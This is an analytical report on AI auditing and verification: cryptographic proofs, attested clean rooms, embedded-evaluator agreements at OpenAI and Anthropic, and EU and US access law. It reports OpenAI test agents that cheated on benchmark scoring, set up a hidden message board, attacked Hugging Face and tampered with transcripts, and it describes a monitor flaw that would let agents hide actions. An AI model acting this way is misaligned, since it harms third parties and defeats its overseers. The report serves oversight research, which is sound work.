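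If a share σ of the work is wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss it is (1 − σ)ᵏ. Song's default is 105 checks for each of three kinds of calculation, chosen to catch companies that falsify at least half of the work. The chance of missing such a company is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even if the company generated 2⁶⁴ proofs in the hope that one would pass, its chance of success would be at most 1 in 2⁴¹, or about one in two trillion.

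The same default lets a company falsify just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer. Song accepts this because the design targets cost-cutting, such as serving a smaller model, which makes nearly all of the work wrong. The default would be a poor defence against a company that slipped a few slanted sentences into its answers. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 691 checks of each kind and about 6.6 times as much proving, and a single altered word could still go undetected.

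Song's system took 450 seconds on a graphics processor for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, at a lower security setting than the one just described. The system comes from a new preprint by one independent researcher, and the argument that its fastest version keeps everything secret is unfinished. Proving with FlashProve, the most efficient earlier system Song knows of, takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read its input.

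X could use proofs like these to answer a question that its August release left open. Without publishing its ranking model, Phoenix, X could commit to it and prove that it estimated a user's chance of reporting a post at 5 in 10,000, not 1 in 10,000. The user could then work out the post's score using the public scoring weights. X would also have to prove that it gave Phoenix the user's real history and that it collected and filtered the posts as its code describes. Because X scores a few thousand posts for each feed, it would probably have to limit the proofs to a random sample of the scores.

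### Proofs about training data

A developer could use similar methods to link a model to its training data, a link that was missing from EleutherAI's trial. The developer would commit to a dataset and prove that the stated training procedure, run on that dataset, produced the committed weights.

These proofs are harder because training repeats the model's calculations for every example and adjusts the weights along the way. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by adjusting only a small set of added weights. Proving one training step on a single example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of examples, one pass through 10,000 examples with the larger model would take about 29 days, not counting the time for the commitments.

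*zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the outcome of training, so it doesn't have to prove every step. It reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds, and an auditor can check a proof in less than half a second. The benchmarks used the dimensions of real models but made-up inputs, so they are evidence about computing time but not about any real model's data. Neither system has been demonstrated on the trillions of tokens used to pre-train a large model.

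With a working proof, a novelist could learn for certain whether a committed dataset contained a book and whether the model was trained on that dataset.

### Audrey Tang's proposal

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, combined several of these methods in a proposal for AI releases. SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, had invited Tang to help with publishing the For You code. Tang's complaint is that a product name doesn't identify a model, because the "Model 4.5" that people use tomorrow may differ from today's. Outsiders also can't confirm that an inspector tested the system they are using, or that the published record of the tests is complete. Tang suggests three steps:

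1. The developer includes a hash of each deployed version in the model's name, and runs the model deterministically so that others can replay its answers.
2. It runs the tests for its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) inside protected hardware, which makes a complete and unalterable record and attests to the software.
3. It puts an identical copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to a condition for releasing it, for example that public models already exceed it on every tracked risk. Anyone can then check the hash and the test record.

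Until the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model had produced particular outputs.

The hash by itself is only the developer's claim about what its servers run. Replaying answers would test that claim, but identical runs often differ even at temperature zero, so an honest developer would often fail an exact replay unless it served the model deterministically. Deterministic serving is slower, and whoever replays the answers still needs matching software and processors. They also need the weights, which stay secret until the escrow opens.

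A more tolerant replay would feed the recorded answer back into the model and check one token at a time, as Karvonen and colleagues do, so that an early mismatch can't cause later ones. At 98% agreement, a 1,000-token answer would contain about 20 mismatches, and an auditor could check whether they were all near-ties. But this tolerance would also let a dishonest developer alter some near-ties on purpose.

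Recording the tests in protected hardware works even if nobody can repeat them, because the record shows what happened in that run. But a developer could run the tests several times and publish only the best result. If a model has a 30% chance of passing on each run, it has a 97% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. The record therefore has to cover every run the developer starts. The servers that answer customers would also need protected hardware, as Apple's do, because otherwise even a perfect record of the tests might describe a model that nobody uses.

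The escrowed copy would let outsiders check the hash exactly, even if the model's outputs varied between runs. To replay the tests, they would also need the settings, the chat template and the serving software, and possibly processors several years old. People might disagree about whether public models had overtaken the escrowed one on every risk, and the copy would stay locked during the dispute.

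### Testing secret weights inside protected hardware

All these methods establish what ran, but not whether it is safe. A developer could list the hash of a backdoored model's weights in a public log, serve exactly those weights, and prove that they produced every answer. Someone still has to test the model, and protected hardware offers a way to do that while keeping the weights secret.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a "clean room" for this purpose. The auditor supplies the tests, the developer supplies the weights, and both agree on the program that will run. The hardware then attests that it is running that program. The weights never leave the clean room, the developer doesn't see the test questions, and the auditor takes away only the agreed results.

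Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, designed a version that gives auditors limited white-box access. They can record activations, change them to see what happens, and compute gradients. The system restricts and monitors what they export.

Pour Demain tried the protection on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. It added about 33% to the running time with the inspection tools attached, compared with about 7% in ordinary use. The difference arises because the protected system encrypts the link between the main processor and the graphics processors. Serving software normally records the hundreds of instructions needed for each token and replays them with a single command. The inspection tools don't work with that shortcut, so every instruction must cross the encrypted link separately.

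Losing the shortcut causes the larger delay. In one set of timings, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the inspection tools and 2.168 seconds with protection as well, nearly five times as long. That would be too slow for a busy commercial service, but an auditor running a fixed set of tests could tolerate it.

McCann-Sayles and Verma are describing a product of their own company, Tinfoil. The trial used GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, so it put no secrets at risk. The developer of a closed model would have to trust the hardware with its most valuable file, the weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma also say that auditors will know they are testing the correct weights. That holds only if the auditors can match the hash of the weights in the clean room to an attestation from the servers that customers use. Otherwise, the developer could bring a better-behaved model to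 the audit.

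## When material is kept from the public, can selected auditors stand in?

A clean room lets an auditor test secret weights, but only if the developer agrees to let that auditor in. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made broader arrangements, giving selected outsiders access to training records, internal systems and staff. Everyone else has to rely on what those outsiders publish. How well that works depends on why the material is secret and who controls the report.

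### Why developers withhold material

Developers have four main reasons for secrecy:

- Gaming. People who can read a filter can write around it, which is why X withheld its spam instructions.
- Misuse. Once weights are public, anyone can train away the model's refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies.
- Trade secrets. A rival could copy a training method that was expensive to develop.
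- Personal data. A training set may contain medical records or, as in Rotterdam, details about people on welfare.

Selected access suits trade secrets and personal data fairly well, because a few people under contract can read a file without making it public. However, CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that developers worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

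The gaming argument seems to conflict with an old rule of security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Engineers now apply the rule to security in general and assume that attackers know the design. TrueCrypt followed the rule, so an attacker who had read all of its public code still needed the user's password.

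The rule works for encryption because a key is small, random and easy to replace. A spam filter has no key, and its secret is how it separates spam from ordinary messages, which is also what an auditor wants to examine. Suppose one in 1,000 rewordings of an advertisement gets past the filter. A spammer with a copy of the filter can test thousands of rewordings privately and post only one that works. A spammer without a copy can still get through, but has to post every attempt and may lose an account each time.

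Learned classifiers fit the rule even worse. An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients and find a successful rewording much faster than by guessing. The company then has to retrain the classifier rather than just change a password, and the same trick may also fool the new version.

This argument applies to the wording of a filter's instructions and the weights of a classifier, but not to everything about them. For example, X could publish how often its filter wrongly flags innocent replies without showing spammers how to evade it. Exemptions are harder to judge. When Clayton Bax revealed that X's filter skips threads started by small accounts, spammers learned where to post, but the owners of those accounts also learned that they had no protection.

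In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone can't justify trust in a leading AI company, because many details about safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want the AI industry to copy others in which independent auditors read secret records and publish conclusions that others can rely on. A review at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how this can work.

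### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw. Hundreds of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three researchers from AI safety nonprofits investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the conditions they worked under.

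The original plan was two days on site. The reviewers started with about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and written reasoning), which OpenAI had picked by searching for known signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the third visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

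The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations.

OpenAI also chose the period the review covered, 26 June to 13 July. This left out message boards that agents had used in training since May, as well as their later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were any good. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general is now suing OpenAI and describes the incident as one of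 80 that showed a "loss of control", a claim the review can't support or refute.

The reviewers could not query the main model involved, an internal research model called HPIM, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They therefore couldn't rerun an agent under changed conditions to test an explanation. They could request data from OpenAI but couldn't search its systems themselves. They also questioned nine of its researchers in some depth.

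### What the reviewers found

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had turned part of an internal software store into a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into through the intended flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that count as proof of success. But they concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the reviewers could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, and those codes would have passed.

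This is a much better explanation than an outsider could have reached. Hugging Face's records could show the break-in and when it ended, but the motive was in the agents' reasoning, and only OpenAI knew how it had set up the scorer.

The reviewers also found that some of their evidence was false. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained commands that differed from the ones the agents had run. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but the reviewers could not rule out subtler ones.

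To check whether they had the right transcripts, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random from OpenAI's copy of the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This is a sensible test, but it would not reveal messages missing from OpenAI's copy.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens. At an average of just one million each, a person reading full time would need more than 30 years. The reviewers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI, and checked samples by hand. They report several mistakes:

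- One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A third described how an attacker had disguised a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project, but failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

All these AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The reviewers noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any. The count of messages and the existence of the attack are therefore more certain than the details of what the agents intended.

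The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. This investigation took six days, and its most useful data arrived at the end.

### Who edited the report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the review. The private version had over 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the reviewers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

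The reviewers also acknowledge that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their judgment calls. They stand by their conclusions. But a selected auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle even when the contract allows harsh findings, and readers can't measure how much this affected the report.

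The public learned much less from another review that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new flaws, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. CNA reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. By contrast, when TrueCrypt's auditors found a flaw, anyone could inspect the code and any later repair.

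### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of the terms.

| Assessor | Task | Main access | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
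| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would safeguards notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, some staff | Two public reports |
| METR | How did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | Public findings after redaction |
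| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's tests of model alignment after training, and what do they miss? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some staff | Public findings, but none about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Internal models and systems, described only as "deep access" | Mainly advice to OpenAI, with some publication |

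Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. It had wanted a broader survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further negotiation.

OpenAI says assessors will see some of the same internal material as its own researchers, including source code and training data, and could "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". It told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

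The main criticism is that assessors have far less freedom than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they interview. If someone not on Apollo's approved list contacts it, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others.

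Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected. One, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators who examined the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Former employees may have grievances, but the published terms support him on the central point, since no employee has to work from a list of approved colleagues.

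Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer's monitoring review. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The terms are stricter for information from employees, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a safety test before a launch. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't establish it independently, Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what the engineer had said.

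The limits on access matter more for some audit claims than for others. Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

The claim about internal use is the most vulnerable, because it is a claim that something never happened. The material OpenAI will provide includes behaviours that its monitors flagged, but these would not include an attempt that the monitors missed. The same problem arose in the Hugging Face review, where a search for known signs of intrusion found about 285 transcripts and a broader search found four times as many. Random samples of unflagged sessions would help, but they would have to be large. If one session in 10,000 contained an attempt, a sample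 of 1,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including one.

None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and thezvi considers checking this the main job of an embedded evaluator. To check it, an auditor would need records of decisions and probably conversations with employees the company did not pick.

### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it gave six employees of the evaluator METR company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture as off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions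 in public as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden text.

These terms apply only to the highest of three planned tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

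Even auditors with employee-level access can be too few for the amount of material. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The Hugging Face reviewers had the same difficulty with a single incident, so he is probably right that a team of six will have to leave much of the company unexamined.

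Google and Meta have allowed lighter reviews. They joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Auditors can evaluate open-weight models without an invitation from the developer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement, so those developers had no say over scope or publication. They also gave METR none of the internal records it saw at other companies.

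### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and a suggested baseline |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for leading developers |
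| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and cover more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

On these descriptions, the Hugging Face review belongs at AAL-1. The reviewers saw unusually deep evidence, but OpenAI assembled it, and the review covered one incident rather than the whole company. The November assessments are at a similar level. Apollo's has some features of AAL-2 because it draws on training data, monitoring records and staff, but OpenAI still decides much of what the team sees. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the strongest candidate for AAL-2, since METR can look for evidence itself and report on the company's practices as well as its models.

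None of these reviews comes close to AAL-4. OpenAI told the Hugging Face reviewers that the transcripts were unredacted, and the reviewers saw no sign of redaction, but a company determined to mislead them could have left out whole files.

Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped to write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and all three organisations would gain influence or work if companies adopted its proposals. The paper includes remedies for conflicts of interest, such as waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a public-interest body to audit the auditors. It also calls for audit findings to expire when the system changes. The monitoring review needed an expiry date from the start, because it covered the system as of 21 July and OpenAI was expanding that system while the researchers tested it.

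### What strangers can no longer check

A selected auditor can see far more than someone who reads public code, but nobody else can repeat the auditor's work. By contrast, any reader of the TrueCrypt audits could get the same source file, find the same line and dispute the severity rating. People no company would have thought to appoint can also examine public code, such as Andres Freund, who found the xz backdoor.

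In the Hugging Face review, the reviewers used a classifier to count the agents that had expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and got at least 20%. Some earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Both figures may be reasonable, but other researchers can't apply their own definition and settle on a number, because the transcripts aren't public.

A company can restore part of this by giving a second team the same material without showing it the first team's conclusions. It could also publish a hash of the transcripts, so that a court or regulator could later confirm it had the same files. OpenAI's four assessors will mostly study different questions, which broadens the coverage but gives readers few chances to compare two answers to the same question.

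### What a report should disclose

Readers who can't check the evidence need to know how the auditors got it. *Audit Cards* (2025) surveys 28 earlier works on AI evaluation and proposes that every report cover six types of context, either in a separate card or within a developer's existing documents. The Hugging Face report includes some information on all six types.

| Type of context | What the Hugging Face report discloses |
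|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Three named researchers, no payment, about $400,000 in free credit |
| Evaluation scope | Seven questions, dates set by OpenAI, and a list of exclusions |
| Methodology | AI agents analysed about 1,300 transcripts, with samples checked by hand |
| Resource access | Six days on site and nine researchers interviewed, but no use of HPIM |
| Process integrity | OpenAI's right to redact, and the effect of its redactions |
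| Review mechanisms | Feedback from OpenAI that led to corrections and edits |

*Audit Cards* also asks auditors to give their justifications, limitations and assumptions throughout. In this case, one assumption was that OpenAI had supplied complete transcripts.

Auditors should disclose more than their fees. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and computing credit from the companies it assesses, and it can't do this work without their cooperation. Apollo Research sells a tool for monitoring AI agents, according to its *About Apollo*, so it has a commercial interest in how companies handle the risks it studies. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic and one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according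 to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. None of this proves bias, but readers should be able to find it in the audit report.

Readers of a redacted report need to know who could make the redactions, on what grounds, and whether they changed the conclusions. METR's practice has varied. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. This is a useful warning, but it leaves readers unsure whether the team asked for changes. For its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had read the unredacted original, so it could assess the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. Readers still couldn't see the redacted passages, but they had METR's opinion on whether the redactions were justified.

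## What rights do outside auditors have to see, test and report?

OpenAI and Anthropic let their assessors in by choice and set most of the terms. An auditor without an invitation has to rely on the law, or on promises that a company makes to everyone. Three rights matter:

- The right to see: obtaining material that the company withholds.
- The right to test: probing a system without getting sued or losing an account.
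- The right to report: getting a finding to someone who can act on it, and publishing it.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Polish than in English. She can test this without internal records, but only if the company leaves her account open while she sends hundreds of questions. If she is right, patients benefit only if the company reads her report or she can publish it.

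### Access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and places its heaviest duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. The DSA gives different people different amounts of access.

| Who | What they can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | The main ranking criteria and a yearly audit report | The platform can cut confidential passages from the report |
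| A user whose post the platform demotes | A statement of reasons | It covers only that decision |
| Researchers, including those at non-profits | Data already public on the platform | Only for research on systemic risks in the EU |
| Vetted researchers | Non-public data | A regulator must approve each project |
| The yearly auditor | All relevant data, premises and answers to questions | The audit covers the platform's legal duties and commitments |
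| Regulators | Data needed to check compliance, and an explanation of the algorithms | They can use the data only for that purpose |

Systemic risks are harms on the scale of a whole society, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections.

Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to explain "in plain and intelligible language" the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria for choosing what a user sees. X could probably comply by explaining that it predicts how a user will react to each post, without revealing that a report counts −234. Article 38 requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, which researchers can compare with the personalised one.

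The yearly audit has stronger rules than most voluntary reviews. The auditors can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. They give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must explain anything they couldn't examine. Unless the opinion is "positive", the platform has a month to say what it will change or justify doing nothing.

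The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It can remove passages that are confidential or would weaken its security if published, but it must send regulators the full version and explain the removals. In OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack, no regulator had the role of receiving a full version and an explanation of what was removed.

The platform still pays the auditors. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, warn that auditors under contract may cater to their clients' interests. They also cite a concern that platforms could use their market power against outside auditors. The DSA's independence rules reduce the first problem, but auditors still want to be hired again.

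### How researchers get non-public data

Vetted researchers don't need the platform's goodwill. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform is established, which for X is Ireland. The regulator in the researcher's own country can make a first assessment.
2. The researcher shows that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need it for the project. They must also disclose their funding and promise to publish the results free of charge.
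3. If the regulator is satisfied, it sends the platform a request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger its security or its trade secrets. It must propose an alternative.
5. The regulator decides within another 15 days.

A researcher testing whether X's feed favours one party's politicians could ask for the scores X gave a sample of politicians' posts. X could object that the scores are a trade secret, but the Irish regulator would decide. The researcher would probably get records of past scores but not the ranking model. They could then compare the parties' scores, but they couldn't change one detail of a post and score it again, as the journalists in Rotterdam did with invented people.

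Those journalists might not qualify as vetted researchers, because a newsroom isn't normally a research organisation. Hartmann and colleagues want the EU to extend data access to investigative journalists and non-governmental organisations.

### Prompts and weights

In his analysis for Onyx Digital Intelligence, Clayton Bax concludes that the DSA's transparency rules don't require X to publish prompts, model weights or source code. X was therefore free to withhold its spam filter's instructions. Bax adds that the rules contain no exemption for material that would help people game the system. The closest provision is the security objection in step 4, which applies only to researchers' requests. X's stated reason for withholding the instructions therefore has no special legal standing, and X would need a better argument if a future law required it to publish them.

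Bax says this is his own reading and not legal advice, but it fits the text. His reading concerns what the public can see. The yearly auditor's right to "all relevant data" is much broader and could plausibly cover prompts and weights when the auditor needs them to judge a legal duty. The same is true of the regulators' right to data. Everyone else would see only the published conclusions.

### The decision against X

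On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Pingen (2025), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches:

- X's paid blue checkmark misled users and exposed them to scams such as impersonation.
- Its archive of advertisements was not transparent or reliable enough for outsiders to study.
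- Its terms of service barred researchers from independently collecting public data, for example by scraping (using a program to copy web pages).

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, X's own procedure for giving researchers data was also full of obstacles. X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark and 90 working days to fix the other two problems.

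The third breach matters most to auditors because it means a platform can't always use its terms of service to stop people from studying it. But the decision was about public data and did not address how X ranks posts.

The Commission turned to that question in January 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* reports that it opened an investigation into Grok and widened one begun in December 2023 to cover X's move to a Grok-based recommender. The Commission can demand information, interview people and inspect the company. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* predicts that the inquiry will show how much of Grok's political bias appears in Phoenix, the ranking model. The inquiry could show this if investigators test the production model, but the Commission might not publish the details.

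The Commission had apparently reached no finding on X's recommender by early December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, was still waiting for the outcome of the Grok investigation. She found that none of X's three yearly risk reports had mentioned Grok as a risk, even though X had built it into the platform. A company that decides which systems to assess can leave out the most harmful one, and an auditor who only checks whether the report is consistent with itself would miss the omission.

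The European Commission's case against TikTok shows how far its powers extend. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission objects to a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed keeps recommending similar content. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports that TikTok might have to test its algorithm regularly and stop using viewing time as a signal. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. None of this required TikTok to make its weights public. A ban on using viewing time would also be awkward for X, whose October 2026 update gave it a model that better predicts how long people will look at a post.

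### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers AI products and the general-purpose models behind them, such as large language models. Under Article 53, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. In the Commission's July 2025 template, developers list the main public datasets, the kinds of licensed and synthetic data, and the websites that supplied the most scraped text, which for most developers means the top 10% of domains by volume.

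A newspaper could learn from such a summary that a developer had scraped its site heavily, but a novelist probably couldn't find out whether the training data contained her book, because the summary doesn't list individual works. The developer writes the summary, and the public has no right to check it against the data.

Under a partial exemption, developers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers keep for regulators and for companies building on the model. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. A model with downloadable weights but a restrictive licence doesn't qualify.

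The exemption has two important limits. Open-source developers still have to publish the training summary and have a policy on copyright. They also lose the exemption if their model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the amount is

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the larger Olmo 3 model, this gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.9 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, roughly a ninth of the threshold. The largest open-weight models can exceed the threshold, and their developers then have the same duties as developers of closed models.

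The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

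This is the closest thing in EU law to a compulsory audit of a closed model, but outside researchers can take part only if the Commission appoints them. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the AI Act, unlike the DSA, gives researchers and civil society no right to data. A university group can therefore apply to a regulator for data on a social network's recommender, but not for a chatbot's training data.

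### The United States

American law gives outside auditors fewer rights. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal bills would require audits of frontier AI companies, but in late November 2026 these were still proposals. Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with auditors. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, to which the public could report misconduct. Rules like these could help readers judge whether to trust an auditor, but they would not give outside auditors a right of access to companies.

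A California law, SB 53, already requires frontier developers to report certain incidents. Goyal and colleagues explain that the duty covers only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face began inside an evaluation and injured nobody, so the law did not require a report.

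### Testing without getting sued or banned

Much useful testing requires no secret material, but it may break a company's rules. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot will write hate speech has to ask it to, and most providers prohibit that. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe three ways in which this discourages research:

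- Companies can close accounts. The authors knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied protected works, and replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars.
- Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company can sue someone who uses a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner allows. A company could argue that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, does exactly that.
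- Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who get round technical protections on copyrighted works.

It is unclear whether a court would apply either law to a researcher who merely typed an unusual prompt, but the uncertainty alone can deter someone who can't afford a lawyer. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover research into bias or hate speech, which isn't security research in the usual sense.

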